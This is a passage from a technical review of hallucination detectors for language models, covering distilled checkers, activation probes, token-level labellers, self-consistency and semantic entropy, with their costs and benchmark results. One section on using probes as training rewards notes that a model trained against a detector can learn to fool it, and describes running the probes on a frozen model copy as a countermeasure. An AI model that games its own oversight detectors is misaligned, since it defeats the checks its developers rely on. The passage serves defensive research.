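| Eliav and colleagues | Not stated | 500 | 60.2 | 55.6 | 66.2 |

The metric can't explain the difference between the top and bottom rows. *MiniCheck* reports balanced accuracy, which equals plain accuracy on the evenly split samples that Eliav and colleagues used. Seo and colleagues use macro-F1 on cleaned labels, which accounts for some of their higher scores.

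The claims differ somewhat. Eliav and colleagues needed 250 unsupported claims from the interview summaries, but the test set has only about 174, so they must have taken some from the validation set, which developers normally use for tuning. But chance differences between samples of 500 should be only a few points, and the gap on LFQA is 30 points. The sample wasn't unusually hard either, since GPT-4o-mini scored 77.6 on it without CLATTER.

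Eliav and colleagues don't state which version of MiniCheck they used. The name covers three original models with 355 to 770 million parameters and a later one with 7 billion, whose synthetic training data came from Llama-3.1 405B. None of the original three scored below 69 on any of these datasets, so using a weaker version would not by itself explain a score of 55.6.

A mistake in running the model is more likely. MiniCheck reads long documents in pieces of about 500 words, and a program that passed it only the beginning of each document would wrongly reject many supported claims. That could have lowered the score on ClaimVerify, where documents average more than 1,800 words, but it is a weaker explanation for LFQA, where documents average 380 words. A wrong input format or a misread output could have affected all three datasets, but the cause can't be determined from the published details.

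The higher scores are more credible because Seo and colleagues also found that MiniCheck performed well when they ran it themselves. Against those scores, CLATTER's advantage looks much smaller. On LFQA, o4-mini with CLATTER scored 86.8, 31 points above the MiniCheck score that Eliav and colleagues reported but less than 2 points above MiniCheck's published score. A developer who downloads a small checker should first confirm that it reproduces its published result on a public test set.

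### New subjects, languages and long documents

A small checker may do well only on text that resembles its training data, while a large general model can read a table or a contract without special training. In the tests by Seo and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 86.7 on the cleaned LLM-AggreFact labels, and an ordinary Llama-3.1 8B scored 63.7. On CoverBench, which includes tables and financial data, MiniCheck scored 60.0, Llama 60.1 and o1 81.9. MiniCheck's training seems to have given it no advantage over Llama there.

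New training data can partly fix this weakness. For ClearCheck, Seo and colleagues had Llama-3.1 405B build chains of facts from Wikipedia. For example, the model might start with the fact that computers execute programs, write a question about what a program is, and find the answer in another article. A claim that combines such facts needs all the articles as evidence, so removing one makes the claim unsupported. Adding 25,200 such examples to ANLI raised the score on HoVer from 75.6 to 81.0 and on CoverBench from 58.5 to 66.0, but barely changed the score on LLM-AggreFact. The gain on CoverBench is encouraging because the new examples came from a different kind of text, but ClearCheck still scored far below o1.

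Si and colleagues tested FaithLens on HoVer but not on CoverBench or the scientific claims in SciFact, so its performance on tables and research papers is unknown.

The original MiniCheck models were trained to check claims using only English examples. Their developers could not measure how well the models work in other languages because they knew of no suitable test set. FaithLens is built on Llama-3.1, which supports several languages, so it may do better, but its published tests don't show this. A service in another language would need to test either checker on its own labelled sample before relying on it.

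Long documents are a problem for MiniCheck because it splits them into pieces, scores the claim against each piece separately, and keeps the highest score. If an article gives the stadium's old capacity at the beginning and mentions the renovation 1,000 words later, no piece contains both facts, and the checker will probably reject a true claim that depends on both. The synthetic documents average less than 200 words, so MiniCheck rarely had to connect distant passages during training.

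The scores on long documents are mixed. On WiCE, where documents average almost 1,700 words, the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck scored 72.2 and GPT-4 scored 80.4. On ClaimVerify, whose documents are slightly longer, MiniCheck scored 74.6 and GPT-4 scored 67.6. Dividing a document into pieces may matter less when one passage contains all the evidence, as it often does for an answer from a search engine.

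### What the hourly price leaves out

At the assumed price of 80 cents per hour, MiniCheck took about 18 minutes to make 13,000 checks, and FaithLens took 7 to 8 minutes to make 1,200. FaithLens is slower because it is larger and writes out its reasoning, but it could still make about 230,000 checks a day on one processor.

The hourly price comes from *MiniCheck*, where it refers to an RTX A6000. Si and colleagues kept that price but used an A800, a different GPU with more memory. If an A800 costs twice as much to rent, each check also costs twice their estimate.

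A live service also pays for the hours when the processor is idle. Renting the processor for a full day costs $19.20, whether it makes ten checks or 200,000. At the prices Si and colleagues measured, the same money pays for about 1,500 checks by GPT-5.2 or 19,200 by DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning. If each answer contains ten claims, GPT-5.2 is cheaper for a service with fewer than about 150 answers a day, and DeepSeek is cheaper for one with fewer than about 1,900. A company that checks its answers in batches can rent the processor by the hour and avoid paying for most of the idle time.

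Commercial models have also become cheaper. On GPT-6 Luna, a check with 2,000 input and 200 output tokens costs 0.03 cents, so $19.20 buys 64,000 checks. FaithLens costs about 0.008 cents per check when fully used. That is roughly 150 times cheaper than GPT-5.2 but only about four times cheaper than Luna. Luna's accuracy on these datasets is unknown, so a developer would have to test it first.

Training adds a one-off cost that neither estimate includes. At the price per check that Si and colleagues measured for DeepSeek, writing explanations for 35,554 examples would cost around $36. Using FaithLens instead of GPT-5.2 would save that much after about 2,800 checks. Si and colleagues used seven A800s for reinforcement learning but don't say for how many hours. A developer who can use the published model unchanged avoids these costs. One who needs a checker for contracts or medical records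 would have to make new examples, have specialists verify a sample by hand, and retrain the model. The specialists' time would probably cost more than the computing.

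## Probes trained on labels from a web-searching model

MiniCheck and FaithLens are cheap because they are small, but each still has to process an answer that another model has written. Probes avoid this extra step. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces activations, a long list of numbers that the next layer takes as input. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the token belongs to a hallucination. The model already computes the activations to write its answer, so the check adds almost no cost or delay.

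The expensive labelling model is still needed to make the training data. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a model with web search to label thousands of long answers, then trained probes to predict its labels. Like SAFE, the probes check answers that have no source document, but they don't search the web.

### Labelling names, dates and citations

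A probe scores individual tokens, so its training labels must mark exact words in the answer. SAFE's facts are unsuitable because SAFE rewrites them, so they may not match the answer's wording. Obeso and colleagues instead label entities, such as people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. Entities have clear boundaries, and a false claim usually contains an invented or misused entity.

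They started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions from SAFE's developers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones. These cover specialised topics, biographies, landmark US court cases and requests for research references. Each prompt also includes an instruction to give as many specific details as possible, which gives a model many chances to hallucinate.

Claude 4 Sonnet reads each answer, copies out the entities word for word and searches the web for evidence. It labels each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information", and Obeso and colleagues count the last two as hallucinated. An entity must be correct in its context as well as real, so a real journal fails if it never published the cited article. Claude occasionally listed entities that were not in the answer, so a program discards any that do not match the text.

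Labelling one answer cost about 70 cents and took 45 seconds. The training data included 22,000 long answers from five open-weight models, which would cost about $15,400 to label at that price. Labelling the 13,000 long test answers would add about $9,100. By comparison, training a probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 took less than two hours on one graphics processor, which costs a few dollars to rent for that long.

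### From activations to a score

The simplest probe is linear. It gives token i the score:

pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b)

Here hᵢ is the list of activations for the token, taken from a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight from w, sums the results and adds a constant b. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b, so the language model stays the same. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

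Labels can cover more words than the mistake itself. If a model writes "born in 2002" and the year is wrong, the label covers the whole phrase, although only the last digits are false. A probe trained to flag every token in such phrases would learn to associate "born" and "in" with errors. Obeso and colleagues therefore use a span-max loss, a training penalty that depends only on the highest-scoring token in each entity. One high score is enough to avoid the penalty for a hallucinated entity, while every token in a supported entity has to score low. Training begins with an ordinary penalty on each token, which gives the probe more to learn from, and gradually shifts to the span-max loss.

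A more accurate version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights inside the language model's layers. The adapters adjust the activations to make hallucinations easier to detect, but also change what the model writes. With unrestricted adapters, Llama-3.1 8B won only 35.9% of comparisons with the original model, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9 to 63.4. Obeso and colleagues largely prevented this decline by penalising changes to the model's output probabilities. The win rate rose to 52.8% and the MMLU score to 71.2, while the probe's AUC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

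### Results for Llama-3.3-70B

The table compares the probes with semantic entropy, which samples several continuations and measures how much their meanings differ. Recall is measured at the threshold where the detector wrongly flags 10% of supported entities.

| Method | LongFact, AUC | LongFact, recall | HealthBench, AUC | HealthBench, recall | TriviaQA, AUC | MATH, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
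| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The training data included neither HealthBench, a set of medical questions, nor MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The probes' good results on MATH suggest that they detect something more general than invented names. The scores on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, are inflated because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five.

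Asking the model directly works much worse than using a probe. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether a sentence in their own long answers contained a hallucination, the AUC was between 0.58 and 0.68. Training the models on this question helped only slightly. The activations therefore seem to contain information about errors that is missing from the models' written verdicts.

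A probe can also check other models' answers. For most pairs of the five models, the AUC was only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the probe checked its own model's answers. This requires running the text through the probe's model, which takes much more computation than checking that model's own answers. However, it could let a developer monitor a commercial model whose activations are not available. The probes on larger models were better detectors, although their adapters also had more trainable weights.

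Labels on one model's answers can also train a probe on another model. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B trained on Llama-3.1 8B's labelled answers scored within 0.02 AUC of one trained on Mistral's own. A developer with a new model can therefore reuse the published data instead of paying for new labels. New labels need not cost much, though. Labelling 2,000 answers costs about $1,400, and that many were enough for LoRA probes on three smaller models to reach AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89 on LongFact.

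Trivia answers are cheap to label because the correct answer is already known, but probes trained only on them scored about 0.10 AUC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUC lower on trivia answers than probes trained on trivia answers.

### Errors in the labels

Obeso and colleagues checked Claude's labels in several ways. In one check, a human annotator searched for evidence on 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 42 of them (84%). With a sample this small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The sample also included only entities that Claude had extracted, so it cannot reveal hallucinations that Claude overlooked.

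For a larger test, a language model rewrote Wikipedia passages as conversation and then inserted 904 factual errors. Claude found 729 of these, a recall of 80.6%. It never extracted the other 175, but it correctly labelled every altered entity that it did extract. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Real answers may be harder to check, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to find.

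These errors affect training because the probe learns to predict Claude's labels. If Claude misses a hallucination, the probe is trained to treat those tokens as correct. Obeso and colleagues reduce this effect by giving tokens outside labelled entities a tenth of the weight of those inside. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but the probe learns the bias in consistent ones.

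The same labelling method produced the test labels, so its errors distort the measured scores as well. Suppose an answer set contains 1,000 entities, 200 of them hallucinated, and Claude labels all 200 correctly but flags 15.8% of the other 800 at random. It then marks 326 entities as hallucinated, 126 of them wrongly. A perfect probe would flag only the 200 real hallucinations. Measured against Claude's labels, it would have a recall of 61% and an AUC of about 0.81.

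The LoRA probe's actual AUC is higher, at 0.90. Hallucinations may be more common in the real test answers, or Claude may make fewer mistakes on them. Claude's mistakes may also follow a pattern that the probe has learned. An obscure but true date, for example, is hard for Claude to confirm online and for Llama to recall, so both may treat it as false. Part of the probe's score would then come from reproducing Claude's errors.

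Hallucinations that Claude overlooks have the opposite effect. The recall of 72% counts only entities that Claude extracted. If Claude overlooks a fifth of the hallucinations in real answers too, and the probe catches none of those, true recall is about 58%.

Labelling the test answers with a stronger model made little difference to the measured scores. When Claude Opus 4 labelled 224 of them, the AUC of the Llama-3.3-70B probe rose from 0.933 to 0.941, even though the probe was trained on Sonnet's labels. Some of the probe's apparent errors were therefore probably mistakes in Sonnet's labels. But two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. Obeso and colleagues also did not train probes on labels from a stronger or weaker model, so it is unknown how much a better labelling model would improve the probe.

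### Too unreliable for production

Obeso and colleagues conclude that "practical reliability remains insufficient for production deployment". Their best probes miss about 30% of the labelled hallucinations and wrongly flag 10% of supported entities, so an answer with dozens of supported entities would typically contain several false flags.

In another test, the system stopped and declined to answer when any token's score exceeded 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted 76.1% of questions and got 27.9% of those right. With the probe, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% right. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from about 549 to 95, and correct answers from 212 to 96. Losing more than half of the correct answers might be acceptable in a medical tool that can refer the question to a doctor, but would be hard to justify in a general chatbot.

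The probes also miss some kinds of error by design, such as a sentence that falsely links real people and organisations but contains no invented entity. Claude sometimes labelled a whole phrase in such cases, so the training data included some examples, but they were a minority.

### Why correct examples are not enough

Labelled errors are expensive, but Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that training a detector on true statements alone, such as the contents of an encyclopedia, cannot work in general.

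Their mathematical model contains many possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. The detector can look up what is true in each world, but it is not told which world is the real one. It receives the real world's true statements one at a time, in any order and with repeats. After each statement, it guesses whether a language model ever produces a falsehood, and it can check whether the model would produce any given statement. The detector succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues show that it can succeed exactly when an algorithm could work out from the same statements which world is real. The computer scientist Dana Angluin established in 1980 which collections of worlds allow this, and few do.

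The detector cannot distinguish a false statement from a true one that has not arrived yet. Suppose the statements are whole numbers, and the language model produces all of them. In one possible world every number is true, and in each of the others only the numbers up to some limit are true. If the detector receives only 1s, it must eventually settle on a limit of 1 and report that the model hallucinates. If 2s then start arriving, it must eventually do the same with a limit of 2. If this continues through all the numbers, every number is true and the model never hallucinated, but the detector has wrongly flagged it infinitely many times.

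(Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number. They call detection impossible there, but it is possible, because the smallest number that arrives eventually identifies the world. The theorem itself does not depend on the example.)

Labelled errors make hallucination detection possible for every collection of worlds. If the detector eventually receives every possible statement with a correct label, it can check whether the language model would produce any statement labelled false, and report that the model hallucinates as soon as it finds one. Any falsehood the model produces will eventually be among the labelled statements.

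Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for expert and human feedback, but the proof requires only that the labels be correct, whether they come from people or a model. It does not show that Claude's labels are good enough. A single true statement labelled "false" would make the method permanently classify a model that never hallucinates as hallucinating, and Claude wrongly flagged about one unchanged entity in six. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether detection remains possible when some labels are wrong, and how many labelled false statements a detector needs.

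The result is also far from practice because it concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, given unlimited time, and not which claim in an answer is wrong. It does not cover checkers such as SAFE that search for evidence about a particular claim. It is a good reason to include labelled errors in training data, but developers cannot use it to predict how accurate a probe will be.

### TokenHD: labelling errors in mathematics

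Web search does little to help find a wrong step in a calculation. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang et al., 2026) introduces TokenHD, which instead combines labels from several models that look for errors in the reasoning. Its detectors are small language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Unlike a probe, they run separately on the finished answer, but they score every token without writing any reasoning.

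The training data contains real mistakes made by GPT-4o-mini, which answered each problem in a large set of mathematics problems twice. Four models, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, produced synthetic labels by quoting the passages they considered wrong. On average, only 64% of their quotations matched the answer exactly, so o4-mini corrected the wording, which raised the match rate to 98%.

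The next step merges the four sets of labels into one score per token. A plain average gives a poor labelling model as much influence as a good one, so Min, Pang and colleagues learned a weight for each model from a small sample with reference labels. With these weights, the merged labels' F1 score for finding wrong tokens rose from 60.2 to 78.2. Detectors trained on the merged labels also did better than detectors trained only on labels from o4-mini, the best of the four models.

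GPT-5 and o3 supplied the reference labels for the tests. They were too expensive to run on all of the roughly 49,000 training answers, so the developers used them only on small samples. The table shows results on Math-500, a set of 500 problems. The F1 score measures how well each model finds the wrong tokens in answers that contain errors.

| Detector | F1, answers with errors | Tokens passed in correct answers |
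|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, before training | 9.9 | 98.9% |
| TokenHD 0.6B | 63.6 | 94.8% |
| TokenHD 8B | 64.6 | 98.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.6 | 98.6% |
| QwQ 32B | 55.1 | 99.8% |
| o4-mini | 71.4 | 99.9% |

The smallest TokenHD detector scored 8.6 points higher than QwQ, a reasoning model with about 50 times as many parameters that helped label its training data. But the detector flagged 5.2% of the tokens in correct answers, compared with 0.2% for QwQ. The 8-billion-parameter version beat QwQ more convincingly, since it had a higher F1 and flagged only 1.3% of those tokens.

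The F1 score also depends on how much text a model marks around each mistake. TokenHD could learn the marking conventions of GPT-5 and o3 indirectly, because their labels probably helped set the weights for its training data, but QwQ had only the instructions. Some of TokenHD's lead may therefore come from marking passages of the right length. Human raters gave the reference labels an average of 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science, but they had help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this was not an independent check.

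TokenHD was less reliable on unfamiliar text. On answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash to the same mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter detector's F1 fell to 41.4, and adding Gemini's answers to the training data raised it by one point. On two sets of programming problems answered by GPT-4o-mini, the detector scored 49.4 and 41.3, and training on labelled code raised these scores to 73.6 and 70.2. A developer may have to pay for new labels for each kind of task. More labels of the same kind help less, since the gains on mathematics slowed after about half of the training data.

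### Probes as training rewards

A developer can also use a probe during training to make a model hallucinate less. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each of millions of sample outputs, and a judge that searches the web for each would be extremely expensive. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, replaced the searching judge with probes.

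Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled answers by Gemma-3-12B, a much smaller model from Google. Gemini extracted about 5 million entities from 76,849 answers and checked each one twice with web search. If the two verdicts differed, the entity counted as "insufficient information". About 23% of the entities were unsupported.

Two of the resulting probes find entities and estimate whether they are hallucinated. When they flag an entity, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it in a short continuation. In one test answer, Gemma wrote that the European Commission blocked a merger of Siemens and Alstom in 2005, but the decision came in 2019. Gemma then wrote that it was not aware of such a case in 2005 and advised the user to check the source.

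Two more probes score these retractions and corrections, and their scores are the main part of the reward. Training a model against a detector can teach it to fool the detector. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model under training cannot raise its reward by altering its own activations.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, from about 17.5 per answer to 7.4. It writes 32 possible retractions or corrections for each flagged entity and uses the probes to select one. The trained model on its own hallucinated only 10% less than the original. Another 35 percentage points came from inserting the retractions and corrections while Gemma was writing the answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 points came from the errors that the retractions and corrections resolved. With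 the same monitoring, the original Gemma reduced hallucinations by about 31%, so more than half of the benefit did not require reinforcement learning.

The probes found 56% of the hallucinations, and 85% of their flags were right. Of the hallucinations they found, the trained model corrected 22%, properly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. When the probes wrongly flagged a true statement, the trained model almost never kept it, whereas the original Gemma kept about 38% of such statements. The trained model thus seems to have learned to change or retract whatever the probes flag, which loses nearly one true statement per answer. The 58% figure already counts these losses as errors.

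Gemini also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools that had produced the training labels. A model that learned to fit Gemini's consistent mistakes would therefore score higher for doing so. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand but do not report how often their judgements matched Gemini's.

Gemma was a poor judge of its own retractions and corrections. The untrained model wrote 256 versions for each flagged entity. Using the probes to choose among them gave a version that resolved the hallucination 34% of the time, compared with 22% when using Gemma's own written ratings. When Prasad and colleagues used such ratings as the reward in an earlier experiment, the model hallucinated more after training, so a cheap labelling model can make hallucination worse.

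Prasad and colleagues compared costs over the first 300 training steps, each with 32,768 samples. At $35 per thousand searches, a Gemini judge would have cost at least 300 × 32,768 × $0.035 = $344,064, before any charge for tokens. Calculating the rewards with probes took 12.43 hours on 128 graphics processors at $2.40 per hour each, for a total of about $3,818, or 90 times less.

However, this comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data. Gemini checked the 5 million entities twice each in batches of ten, which takes about a million requests, and also graded roughly 660,000 retractions and corrections. At the same price per search, this labelling would cost about $58,000. That raises the total cost of the probes to about $62,000, so for this one run they were between five and six times cheaper than a searching judge. If a developer reused the labels, each further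 run would cost only the few thousand dollars for computing rewards.

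## Detectors that use no strong labelling model

Probes and small distilled checkers still need a strong model to make their training data. Other detectors make little or no use of one. Some compare an answer with its source using simple measures, some have the model answer again, and some use the probabilities or activations that a language model computes as it processes text.

### Four detectors on a laptop

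*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (Faujdar and Kadvani, 2026) measured how well detectors work on a laptop's CPU. They used HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT wrote plausible but false answers, dialogue replies and summaries. Each task had 1,000 examples for setting thresholds and 2,000 for testing, and about half were hallucinated.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the source and the answer share in the same order. Semantic similarity turns each text into one list of numbers and compares the lists. BERTScore does the same for individual tokens. The fourth detector is an entailment classifier with 184 million parameters, trained on public entailment problems. The ensemble is a weighted average of the semantic similarity and entailment scores.

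The table gives the AUC for each task, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Detector | Question answering | Dialogue | Summarisation | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.817 (0.797–0.838) | 0.612 (0.586–0.638) | 0.563 (0.538–0.588) | 900 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.736 (0.715–0.757) | 0.656 (0.632–0.679) | 0.528 (0.503–0.553) | 58 |
| BERTScore | 0.821 (0.802–0.838) | 0.637 (0.614–0.661) | 0.469 (0.442–0.493) | 62 |
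| Entailment | 0.795 (0.774–0.816) | 0.713 (0.692–0.735) | 0.567 (0.542–0.592) | 3.9 |
| Ensemble | 0.873 (0.858–0.888) | 0.749 (0.729–0.770) | 0.574 (0.549–0.598) | 3.7 |

The ensemble beat the next best detector by 0.052 on question answering (interval 0.032 to 0.073) and by 0.036 on dialogue (0.015 to 0.057). On summaries it led by 0.007, with an interval that includes zero. BERTScore had the highest F1 on summaries, 65.8, but only because it flagged nearly all of them.

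Even the best result would be hard to use in a live service. At the chosen threshold, the ensemble caught 77% of the false answers to questions and wrongly flagged about 16% of the correct ones. If one answer in ten were false, about two thirds of its flags would be mistakes. On dialogue, it wrongly flagged about 41% of the correct replies.

The scores on question answering may also be too high. Faujdar and Kadvani had the three overlap detectors treat more overlap with the source as a sign of hallucination, because ChatGPT's false answers repeat more of the source than the correct answers do. Many correct answers are very short, such as "two", while the false ones are often full sentences. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) likewise found patterns in HaluEval's answer lengths. A detector can therefore score well by recognising how ChatGPT wrote the false answers, which would not help it detect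 a chatbot's own mistakes.

### Where the entailment detector fails

In question answering, the entailment detector's false alarms were mostly short answers such as "Queen Margrethe II", which give it too little text to confirm. It missed fluent but invented claims, such as "Belk was founded in Birmingham, Alabama". In dialogue, it missed plausible errors, such as the wrong director for a film.

When checking summaries, the classifier often lacked the evidence because Faujdar and Kadvani gave it only the first 800 characters of each source, and the median source has 3,458. Doubling the limit to 1,600 characters raised the AUC from 0.567 to 0.629. Doubling it again to 3,200 lowered the AUC to 0.577, because most inputs were then longer than the classifier was designed for.

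Splitting the source into pieces, as MiniCheck does, and averaging the best match for each sentence of the summary raised the AUC to 0.683, but needed about 20 times as many comparisons. If each takes as long as before, checking one summary takes about five seconds on the laptop. An AUC of 0.683 is still low, so truncation explains only part of the failure. HaluEval's false summaries usually change a single fact in a long text that is otherwise correct, and a small classifier may miss the change even when it has the right passage.

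### Asking the model again

When there is no source to check a chatbot's answer against, a developer can ask the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a sign of possible hallucination. Facts the model has learned should recur across the answers, while invented details should vary. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced this method for whole passages.

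They had GPT-3 write 238 passages on subjects from Wikipedia, then 20 more versions of each. In one variant of the method, a language model answers whether each version supports a given sentence of the original. The sentence's score is the share of versions that do not support it:

score = versions that do not support the sentence / all versions

This variant still needs a capable model, because smaller ones such as LLaMA couldn't make these comparisons reliably. Other variants use a small entailment classifier or measure word overlap.

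The extra versions are expensive to generate and compare. The passages average 185 tokens and eight sentences, so on GPT-6 Astra the original costs about 0.9 cents and 20 more versions cost 18.5 cents. Comparing each of the eight sentences with each of the 20 versions takes another 160 calls, which cost about 37 cents if each has 230 input tokens and a one-word answer. The total is about 56 cents, slightly more than the 50 cents estimated for checking a 35-fact biography against Wikipedia with the same model. Using an entailment classifier for the comparisons avoids most of the 37 cents, but the developer still pays for the 20 versions.

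### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers by their wording causes false alarms, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. The simplest version of semantic entropy is then:

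semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all groups. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose, with invented counts, that ten answers fall into three groups.

| Answer | Count | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
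| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is 0.90, on a scale from 0 (all ten answers agree) to 2.30 (all ten differ). With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would flag this question even though most of the answers are right. Semantic entropy measures only disagreement, so the score would be the same if six answers named G12D and three named G12C.

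Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on short answers from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using ten samples per question. The average AUC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping. They used GPT-3.5 to determine which answers matched. Comparing two short sentences is easier than checking a fact, but grouping ten answers takes 18 entailment checks even when they all agree, and more when they don't. The grouping can also be wrong. In one case, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", so a correct date looked uncertain.

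### Errors the model repeats

Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If all ten answers wrongly named KRAS G12D, the entropy would be 0 and the method would not flag the error. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well semantic entropy detects self-consistent errors, which they defined as wrong answers whose meaning was repeated in all 15 further samples. For Llama-3.1 8B on science questions, its AUC was 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on others. An AUC of 0.46 is below chance, because the self-consistent errors were selected because every sample agreed, while the model's correct answers sometimes vary.

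Self-consistent errors also make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. In two families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. Tan and colleagues didn't test models as strong as those of late 2026, but if the trend continues, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of errors.

A second model can help because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model process each answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on its own activations had an AUC of 0.825. Adding a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUC to 0.845, and using the 70-billion-parameter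 Llama instead raised it to 0.879. The questions came without a source, so the larger model probably helped more because it contains more factual knowledge.

### HALT: probabilities already computed

A model calculates a probability for every possible next token as it writes, so a detector can look for uncertainty in these probabilities without sampling more answers. Manakul and colleagues found that GPT-3's token probabilities were a strong baseline. The usual method averages the probabilities into one number, which hides brief uncertainty over a name or date.

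HALT (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) uses the log-probabilities of a response's tokens in sequence. For each token, it takes the 20 highest log-probabilities, the most that many commercial services return, and adds five measures, such as how evenly probability is spread over the alternatives. A network with 5 million parameters processes the sequence in both directions, then classifies the response using the 15% of tokens with the strongest signals. Shapiro and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 responses from existing datasets. Training took 10 to 25 minutes on one graphics processor.

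On a benchmark covering ten kinds of task, HALT scored a macro-F1 of 67.0 using Llama-3.1 8B's probabilities. A classifier trained on the text of the same responses, with about 30 times as many parameters as HALT, scored 61.9. The probabilities therefore contain information about errors that this classifier could not get from the text.

HALT's results vary greatly between models. On algorithmic reasoning, it scored 76.8 with Llama's probabilities and 32.7 with Qwen2.5-7B's. A detector trained on Llama fell from 67.0 to 54.0 overall when used on Qwen, so each model needs its own detector.

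HALT is also weaker when the model writes from a given source. RAGTruth contains answers, summaries and data descriptions written by six language models, in which annotators marked everything that the source contradicts or does not support. HALT had a macro-F1 of 65.7 on it, while Lettuce, a 150-million-parameter classifier trained on RAGTruth's text, scored 80.0. Token probabilities measure how expected each word was, but a model can assign high probability to a statement that its source contradicts.

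HALT had a higher AUC than the published score for SelfCheckGPT on SQuAD reading-comprehension questions (0.90 against 0.65), but a lower one on conversational questions (0.65 against 0.91) and news summaries (0.59 against 0.68). SelfCheckGPT used 20 extra answers. Shapiro and colleagues did not compare HALT with a strong labelling model or measure its running time.

In most of the HALT tests, Llama also had to process text that other models had written. The method is nearly free only when the developer already has the probabilities from the original answer.

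### A small model as the reader

In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026), Singh, Paudel and Roy use a small open-weight model to check any chatbot's answers for hallucinations. The model processes the source, question and answer without generating text. They measure its activations, especially how much attention each part of the model gives to the source while processing the answer. Classifiers trained on 72,135 labelled examples then turn these measurements into a score.

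With seven different readers, from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the best AUC on RAGTruth ranged only from 0.814 to 0.836. The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.822 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.819. This difference is probably chance, although Singh and colleagues present it as evidence that bigger is not always better. They give no confidence intervals for their test set of about 2,260 answers, but intervals in the laptop benchmark, with 2,000 answers, were about ±0.02. On LLM-AggreFact, which they did not use for training, the larger Llama did better, with a balanced accuracy of 68.6 against 67.1.

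The small effect of size is more credible, since the 0.5-billion-parameter reader reached 0.825. But all seven systems share some inputs that don't depend on the reader, such as the score of HHEM-2.1, an existing hallucination checker, and the length of the answer relative to the source. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found that one model hallucinated in 27% of the shortest fifth of its responses on RAGTruth and 85% of the longest fifth. Length alone is therefore a useful clue on RAGTruth, and sharing such clues makes the readers look more alike.

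The system also depends partly on a strong model, because about a tenth of its training examples are MiniCheck's synthetic ones, which GPT-4 helped write. It still scored 5 to 8 points lower than MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact. Singh and colleagues attribute this gap to cutting training sources to 1,200 characters, when those in LLM-AggreFact average about 3,000. The relationship between word overlap and hallucination even reversed on the longer documents, which is another reason to distrust overlap detectors tuned on one dataset.

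### Runtime and accuracy in OpenHalDet

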